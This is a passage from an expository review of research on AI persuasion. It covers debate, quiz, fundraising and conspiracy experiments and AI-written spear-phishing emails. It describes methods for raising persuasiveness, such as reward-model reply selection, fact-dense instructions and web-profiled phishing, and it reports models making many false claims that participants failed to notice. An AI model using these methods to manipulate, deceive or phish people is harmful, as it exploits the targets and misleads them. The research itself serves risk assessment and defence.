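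People also guard against influence, especially if they know where it comes from. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares talking to an AI with watching a film. Early audiences ducked when a train came towards them on the screen, but later audiences sat through far more realistic films because they knew they were in a cinema. The post also argues that imitations usually have some detail that gives them away to anyone who keeps looking. That helps an employee who has time to look, but a call-centre agent with a queue of callers and a poor telephone line has little chance to notice such details.

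People often persuade others by offering something in return, as when an employer offers a salary or a friend offers companionship. A model has no money or social standing of its own, but it can offer useful advice, and a criminal using it can supply the money.

Finally, people can end the conversation. Yudkowsky's rules kept gatekeepers talking for at least two hours, but an ordinary user who finds a chatbot pushy can leave without the social consequences of hanging up on a relative. This protection is weakest for the employees whom social engineers most want to reach. Help desk agents and accounts clerks are paid to answer strangers, and an agent who hangs up on a caller with a genuine problem may get a complaint.

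## Can AI change people's minds better than skilled humans can?

Researchers have studied opinion change more than the other three things a persuader can achieve, because they can measure it by asking the same question before and after a conversation. Human experts beat machines in the first comparisons. In the most recent one, AI beat champion debaters by a wider margin than the champions beat ordinary people.

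### From Project Debater to GPT-4

IBM's Project Debater, which its developers presented in *Nature* in 2021, was the first fully autonomous system that could debate a person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, write that it performed promisingly in competitive debates but fell short against human experts. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, point out that IBM had also made the task easier by using simplified, shortened debates for fairly inexpert audiences. Their own system, DeepDebater, can get through a full two-team competitive debate, and they report that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. But coaches judge how well a case is built, and a well-built case may not change listeners' minds.

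Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, directly measured whether people changed their minds. They recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

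GPT-4 did best when it had these facts. The odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were then 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two humans (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 1.81 / (1 + 1.81), or 64.4%. This means that if one participant debates GPT-4 and another debates a human, and one of them moves further towards the opponent's side, there is a 64.4% chance that it is the one who debated GPT-4. If GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, the chance would be 50%.

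Without the personal facts, GPT-4 had only 22% higher odds than humans, a difference that could easily be chance. Humans who received the facts did no better than humans who didn't. The original article concluded that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The p-value for the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data is 0.07, not 0.04. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than humans, but the experiment can't establish that the data were the reason.

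In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, the debates tended to move participants away from their opponent's side and towards the one they had been told to defend. The human opponents were therefore a low standard to beat. They were also ordinary online workers, who had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so the humans wrote more.

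Participants recognised GPT-4 in about three out of four debates, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. This may be because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing than conceding to a person, but Salvi and colleagues note that the cause could run the other way, with people guessing "AI" because the arguments were good.

### Paying people to persuade

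People with nothing to gain may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides in the experiments for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) In the main experiment, 888 people took an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and could earn money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers followed them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

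Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when the persuader argued for the wrong one. Some people would have picked the wrong answer anyway, so the harm is better measured by comparison with people working alone, who got 70.2% right. A human arguing for the wrong answer lowered this to 62.4%, and Claude lowered it to 55.1%, about twice as large a drop.

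Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to social engineering, because an impostor also needs the target to accept something false. But the experiment was a quiz, and a help desk agent has more reason to check a claim than someone taking a quiz, because they may lose their job if they believe a false one.

Claude's lead over the humans shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, while the humans' results stayed level. Most of Claude's decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers had learned to distrust it. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed it only 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resisting a human in the same way made no significant difference to how often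 they followed the human afterwards. Such a decline would hardly affect an attacker who needs to persuade someone only once, but it might hinder one who plans to deceive the same person for weeks.

The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it beat them at arguing for wrong answers. The follow-up included no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment.

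They also looked for an explanation in the chats. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. When the researchers tested several features of the writing together, only the use of words such as "completely" and "totally" explained a significant part of Claude's lead. They rightly advise caution about this result, because DeepSeek used such words even more often and persuaded fewer people.

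### An average of nearly zero

Other comparisons had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which GPT-4's messages matched or beat those of professional political consultants, and another in which GPT-3's propaganda was slightly less persuasive than the human-written originals. In a third experiment, which tested 24 models against human writers, even leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had no significant advantage.

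*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results that were similar enough to average. It included only experiments that compared a model directly with humans, used different participants for each, and reported enough statistics. Seven studies qualified, including those on GPT-4's debates and Claude's quiz, with a total of 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants.

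Because the studies used different scales, Hölbling and his co-authors converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_AI − M_human) / s

Here M_AI and M_human are the average results of the AI and human persuaders, s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. In the quiz experiment, Claude's overall lead was 7.6 points and the standard deviation was about 20, so g is about 0.38. The average g over all 12 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a noticeable advantage on average.

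The results behind this average differ widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences among the studies rather than chance, but twelve results are too few to find out which differences mattered. When the researchers put the model, the format and the topic into a single regression, dialogues came out well ahead of single messages, but GPT-3 also came out ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-3 results came from single messages and all the Claude results from dialogues, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. The researchers warn that the regression may fit noise.

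### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The debate and quiz experiments didn't require human persuaders to show any talent for persuasion before taking part. For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought out talented people, trained some of them and offered them prizes. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

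Three of the experiments concerned political opinions. Each participant first rated one of ten policy positions, such as keeping the UK's monarchy or raising its state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random with a human or an AI, and the two took turns writing. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants could leave after the second turn, but half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Afterwards, participants rated the position again.

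Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. People may answer differently the second time simply because someone has asked them twice, or because a friendly chat has put them in a better mood. The researchers therefore count as persuasion only the shift beyond that of this control group, in percentage points (pp). They estimated it with a model of this form:

rating after = rating before + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

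The last two terms account for some persuaders being better than others and for many participants having more than one conversation.

The study compared six AI models from four developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with four groups of people. The researchers instructed all the models to persuade mainly by giving information, which had worked best in earlier research.

The first group was 132 ordinary online workers. For the second, 1,154 workers competed in a separate tournament with four elimination rounds over three weeks, and 87 of the best went on to face AI. The third was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could choose the issues they expected to argue best. The fourth group, in a later experiment,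 was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers among the tournament winners, the debaters and the canvassers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond control group | AI's lead | 95% confidence interval of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 6.7 to 9.7 |
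| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Adding the two middle columns gives AI's own effect, about 13 percentage points. That would move someone from 40 on the scale (mild disagreement) to 53 (close to neutral). This is a large effect for one conversation, but far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

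Selection and training helped the humans. The debaters changed people's views almost twice as much as ordinary workers did. But the canvassers, despite their experience of thousands of conversations, did no better than amateurs who had won an online tournament, so experience in one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was largest with people who initially disagreed with the position and smallest with people who already agreed, perhaps because their views had less room to move. The lead was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue.

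### Coaching, and the search for one better human

People have become better at board games by studying programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could improve the same way. They invited the debaters back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

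The debaters copied some of what they saw, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable factual claims. But they were only 1.0 pp more persuasive than before, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may be due to chance. Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp before the coaching and 4.1 pp after it. (The table's 4.6 pp pools the experiments.) Eight hours is not much training, and the coached debaters had the best result of any human group, so longer practice might narrow the gap further. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's writing speed and message length.

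Some individuals could still be far more persuasive than their group's average, so the researchers estimated the effect of each ordinary worker, tournament winner and debater separately. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people because the coached debaters count twice. Debaters had about 18 conversations each on average in the first experiment, few enough that one could score well by luck. To correct for this, the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The highest human estimate was then 9.9 pp, from a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for AI in the same analysis.

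Without that correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI, chance would have produced about 16.

Hackenburg and colleagues also calculate that a new person from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. That calculation assumes that talent follows a bell curve within each group, and a curve fitted to a few dozen debaters is a poor guide to how well an exceptional person would do. It is reasonable to conclude that people who can beat AI are rare among debaters and online workers, but this doesn't settle whether they exist elsewhere.

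### Asking for money

Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, so the fourth experiment measured whether people would give up money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a single donation achieves.

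AI increased donations about three times as much as the canvassers did. In the June 2026 preprint, AI increased donations by 17.2 percentage points of the £1 bonus over the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.4 points, a difference of about 11 pence per person. In the revised version, the increases are 21.3 and 6.6 points, a difference of about 15 pence.

The difference in pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the ratio divides by the canvassers' effect, which is uncertain. In the preprint, the confidence interval for that effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pp, so the canvassers may have raised almost nothing beyond the control group or nearly as much as AI did. The interval for AI's lead, from 6.4 to 15.1 pp, is well above zero. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

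Participants rated AI above the canvassers on every mechanism of persuasion they were asked about, including some Claude wasn't instructed to use, such as getting people to picture themselves donating or to build on a small commitment. They also found AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are weak evidence of what caused the donations, since someone who has just decided to give may rate the whole conversation more favorably. But they do count against the idea that AI is better than people at presenting facts but worse at conveying warmth, at least in writing.

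A donation is compliance, which goes further than a change of opinion, but this was about the easiest kind of compliance to get. Participants had only just earned the money as a bonus, and the charity was famous and honest. Nobody had warned them against donating, whereas an employee who receives a strange request for a password has had training to refuse it.

### Why the two results differ

The meta-analysis found no difference between AI and people, and a few months later Hackenburg's team found a large one. The most obvious explanation is that the models had improved. Five of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025. When they added the studies by date, the average began below zero, in the humans' favour, and rose to about zero. They caution that newer studies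 also used more dialogues, so better models may not fully explain the rise.

The format probably matters at least as much. Seven of the 12 comparisons were between single messages. A person writing one message can spend an hour on it, and the reader sees only the finished text. In a live chat, the person has to think and type while someone waits, whereas a model can answer at length almost immediately. Instructions can remove this advantage, as when GPT-4 had to debate in one or two sentences at a time.

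The difference is harder to explain by the choice of human opponents. Hackenburg's team recruited far better persuaders than most earlier researchers had, which should have made AI's lead smaller. But some of the earlier studies compared the model with a polished text, such as a real propaganda article, instead of a person typing replies. A mediocre writer with time to revise may be harder to beat than a champion debater who has 90 seconds for each reply. The meta-analysis did not record how skilled the human persuaders were, so it can't be used to test whether their skill explains the difference.

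To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary both the model and the format while keeping the same human persuaders. For now, Hackenburg and colleagues provide the better evidence on live text conversations with recent models. The meta-analysis is still informative about single messages, the form most phishing emails take, though the models it covers are now old.

### Persuasion outside the experiment

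Participants in Hackenburg's experiments earned about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to read long messages from a stranger. Outside a paid study, a persuader has to get someone's attention and hold it for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. In a survey of the same participants months later, much of the change in opinion had faded, whether the persuader had been human or AI.

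The chat software also put the humans at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The debaters had spent hours on research but had to write every sentence from scratch. Campaigners and fraudsters can paste answers they have prepared and tested, which would save them much of the time the debaters lost.

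All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. The canvassers were probably more used to talking than typing, and nobody can use a friendly voice in a text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier experiments found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text. They are more doubtful that AI would persuade people better than someone they already know and trust. On the telephone, a machine can also no longer deliver 300 words in an instant, because listeners can't take in speech much faster than a person can produce it.

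The experiments also didn't include salespeople, negotiators or anyone who deceives people professionally. Debaters train to win arguments in front of judges, and the ten policy questions suited that skill. A negotiator has to find out what the other side wants, and an impostor has to stay believable when asked something the script doesn't cover. The experiments didn't test either ability in the humans or the AI.

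The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. An organisation with that purpose has some interest in finding that AI is powerful. The researchers limited their freedom to look for such a result by registering the design and main analyses of all four experiments in advance, though not those of the later survey. They have published enough data and code for others to reproduce their figures. But apart from 24 examples, the institute does not release the conversations, because many contain personal details and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders therefore know the results but can read very little of the conversations, as with Yudkowsky's role-plays.

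## What makes AI persuasive?

AI lost its entire lead over champion debaters when Hackenburg's team made it write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters did. The amount AI can write is therefore the obvious candidate for why it is persuasive. But a model might also persuade because it is large, because it was trained to persuade, because it tailors its arguments to the listener, or because it makes false claims. Researchers have tested all of these explanations, and their results don't always agree.

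### An AI at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of their study with debaters and canvassers, explain how they set the limit. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. For the second experiment, the researchers held back each of the limited AI's replies for about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow a word limit only loosely, so each one got a new target every day:

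target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations finished. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. The final average was 55 words.

The limited AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the unlimited one. It tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). However, the limited AI probably still wrote about a quarter more in total than the debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7.

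Participants were randomly assigned to the limited AI, so the limit must have caused the drop. But the limit changed several things at once. Shorter messages contain fewer arguments, and slower ones may lose the reader's attention. Long messages that arrive instantly may also give people less chance to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this last possibility and point out that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster. AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

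### Counting claims

They favour an explanation based on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The limit cut the number of claims from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well they felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

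Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 conditions, each of them a group of human persuaders or a version of AI. They plotted the average persuasive effect of each condition against its average number of claims, on a scale where every doubling of claims counts the same, and drew the best-fitting line. A standard measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the overall average).

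The line accounts for 89% of the variation among the 13 averages (R² = 0.89). This figure does not measure how much claims affect whether a given person changes their mind, because each average covers hundreds of conversations and hides nearly all the differences between individuals. Thirteen points is also a small sample. R² was also 0.89 among humans alone, but that line is based on only four groups.

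The comparison is also correlational, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more claims while keeping everything else the same. World-class debaters make more claims than ordinary online workers, but they also choose and organise their arguments better, and either skill could be what persuades people.

Some further analyses suggest that the number of claims explains AI's lead better than the alternatives do. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. AI used words such as "completely" less often than the human persuaders did, so such words can't explain its lead here, although they seemed to explain Claude's lead in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

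Even if claims are what persuade people, it isn't clear how. Each claim might persuade a little. Or most claims might have no effect, but a longer list is more likely to contain one that matters to a particular reader. Or readers might hardly weigh the claims and take their number as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit all three explanations.

### Size, training and instructions

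An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, had already pointed to claims as a source of AI's persuasiveness. It included three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion much as in the later study, and varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

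| What changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| The developer's own post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models with and without a reward model | 2.3 pp |
| Instructions | Use facts and evidence, against a general instruction to persuade | 2.3 pp |
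| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of general text, for example to make it helpful in conversation. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 percentage points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

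A reward model predicts how much each possible reply will change the participant's opinion. The researchers trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A persuader can therefore do without the most advanced model, but it needs thousands of recorded conversations with measured results. The method added only about 0.6 percentage points on average to commercial models.

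The effects of other kinds of training are less clear. Training Hackenburg's open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 835 Americans in which a small model became more persuasive after training on persuasive arguments. A further stage that taught it to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing. The two studies' results are hard to compare because the small model had first been trained on conspiracy websites, to stop it from refusing, and it wrote texts instead of chatting.

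Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to rely on facts and evidence worked best. Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal experiences.

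The instructions that worked better also produced more claims. On average, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp. At that rate, losing 25 claims would have made the limited AI 7.5 pp less persuasive, not 4.2, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones. Across all the conditions in *Levers*, claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion, which is a strong relationship but only half the 89% found across the 13 conditions in the later study.

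### Taking the facts away

Researchers can test whether facts make AI persuasive by removing them from its arguments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that a short conversation with AI could greatly reduce belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could barely change. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments, with 2,193 Americans, that tested which parts of the method made it work. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

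In the ordinary version, belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it fell by only 3.8. No other change made a detectable difference, including telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, and telling the model to inform instead of persuade. However, the comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so a friendly tone or an appearance of neutrality may still contribute.

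In one of the changes, the researchers told the model to be brief. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26. At the rate found in *Levers*, making eight fewer claims should have lowered the effect by about 2.6 points, but the short version did 2.7 points better, with a 95% credible interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. This suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters, although the subject and the model were different from those in *Levers*. A model that has just read someone's reasons for a belief can answer those reasons, and brevity may cut mainly the claims that don't address them.

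An experiment on recent events also suggests that relevance matters. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both groups took part within days of the event, when little was known. Discussing their theory with AI lowered participants' belief in it by about 7 points more than a chat about something else did. It also lowered belief more than a plain list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk.

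Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions that invited reflection and recommended reliable sources. Facts are therefore a great help in persuading people, but a model can be somewhat persuasive without many of them.

Elections provide similar evidence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects on voters' preferences were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Facts and arguments about policy persuaded voters better than arguments about the candidates' personalities, according to Nature Asia (2025), a press service of the paper's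 publisher. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that effects might differ in a real campaign.

### True and false claims

Telling models to use facts made them less accurate. In *Levers*, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when the researchers told it to provide information. The reward model and the developer's newer post-training also made models more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination they could assemble would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

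False claims may be only a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to invent information, which did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the study with debaters and canvassers, participants gave little sign of noticing false claims. Their ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the actual share of false claims (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The more claims a partner made, the more participants felt they had learned, and false claims contributed to that feeling as much as true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion slightly better than the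 number of accurate claims.

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, AI should be able to talk them into a false belief about as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts could easily be due to chance, even though 23% of the model's claims for the theories were false, compared with only 4.5% of its claims against them.

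Debunking still had some advantages. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Also, after the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

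In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It did about as well as before when arguing against the theories, but raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for them. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it never did, and often argued against it instead. But even when it followed the instruction, its effect was only about two thirds as large as before. It made nearly as many checkable claims per conversation as the unrestricted model (12.0 against 12.6, averaged over both directions), so the content of the claims must have mattered as well as their number.

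This is compatible with listeners being unable to spot lies. Persuaders have more need to invent evidence for a false case than for a good one, because they soon run short of convincing truths. Where the truth is ambiguous, as in much of politics, lying may add little.

True claims can mislead too. When the standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. A fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time would find little wrong with such a conversation.

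### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people worry that AI will use each person's data to find the argument that works on them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such tailoring makes AI more persuasive, partly because few were large enough to detect a small effect.

The best-known evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but their correction made it much weaker. Dalmiere and colleagues summarise four other studies, in which ChatGPT's tailored messages about subjects such as exercise and charity influenced 1,788 participants more than untailored ones did. In Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, tailored texts by GPT-4 changed political opinions no more than a neutral text did. They did not test an untailored version, so tailoring may not explain the result.

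Direct comparisons of tailored and generic AI messages on political issues have mostly found little difference in persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages using data about individual users. These messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one.

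*Levers* could detect much smaller differences. It tested three methods, ranging from telling the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons to training it on age, gender, ideology and other details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 pp. This is the best estimate for political argument. It suggests that personal data help only slightly, and that a persuader would gain more from better instructions.

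These comparisons largely leave out a second kind of personalisation, in which a model with no prior information about a person reads their replies and answers the objections they raise. In *Levers*, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was smaller. In *Just the Facts*, a single message answering the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so a persuader may be able to learn most of what it needs to know about a listener by asking them.

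### From an argument to a request

In nearly all these experiments, the persuader was arguing for a position. A caller who wants a password reset mainly has to convince the listener of their identity, and reciting 37 facts would take minutes and make an ordinary request look strange.

Accuracy also matters more here. An agent with the personnel record on the screen can spot a wrong employee number, whereas a participant chatting about pensions usually can't tell that a statistic is false. An impostor uses personal data to pass a check rather than to choose an argument, so the data are more useful to the impostor than the 0.43 pp figure suggests. Tailored phishing uses personal data similarly, to make a message look as if it came from someone the target knows.

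Some direct evidence also suggests that dense information changes opinions more effectively than it prompts action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was less effective at getting people to act politically, and in which AI's effects on opinion and behaviour could be unrelated. They chose different instructions for their own fundraising experiment.

But AI is still a strong persuader without its advantage in volume. When limited to a debater's pace, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. That result comes from written arguments and may not hold for phone calls, but it is a better guide to them than the result for the unlimited AI.

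AI may lose some of its advantage in a three-line email, depending on why making many claims persuades people. If each claim adds a little, a short email will persuade less because it has room for very few. If a long list works because it probably contains the one argument that persuades a particular reader, attackers can keep each email short and send different arguments to different employees. If people take a lot of detail as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, two or three details that only an insider would know might be enough, and pretexting has always relied on such details.

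## Can AI trick people into clicking, disclosing or granting access?

Researchers mostly test whether AI can get people to do something risky by sending them fake phishing emails with harmless links and counting the clicks. Some also put a form behind the link and count how many people fill it in. Large employers already run such exercises, so researchers can join one and reach thousands of people during their normal work. The emails are short and ask for one click, so if AI does better than people here, the reason can't be that it makes more claims than a person has time to type.

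### Experts and AI at 54%

Heiding, Lermen, Schneier and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with phishing experts in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The click rates first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and asked for their affiliation and field. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing.

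The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got a generic email adapted from real spam, and 3 of 26 people clicked (12%). Human experts wrote the email for the second group, and 13 of 24 clicked (54%). For the third group, an AI system searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used it to write an email without human help, and 14 of 26 clicked (54%). The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct its work, and 14 of 25 clicked (56%).

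It is tempting to conclude that AI now equals human experts, but the groups are far too small for that. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two click rates is roughly

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. For the experts and the unaided AI, this gives 28 percentage points. AI could therefore be 28 points worse than the experts or 27 points better, and the experiment would quite often produce the same tie. To get the margin down to 5 points, the researchers would have needed about 760 people in each group. The result does establish that AI's emails beat the generic one, because the plausible range for AI (35% to 71%) lies above the range for the control group (4% to 29%).

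The experts also wrote just one email, about a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, whereas AI wrote a separate email for each person. In 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email, the links accidentally displayed wrongly. Oddly, 72% of the people who got those copies clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13, or 38%. The experts might have done worse than AI without the accident, but they might have done better than AI if they'd had half an hour to research each target.

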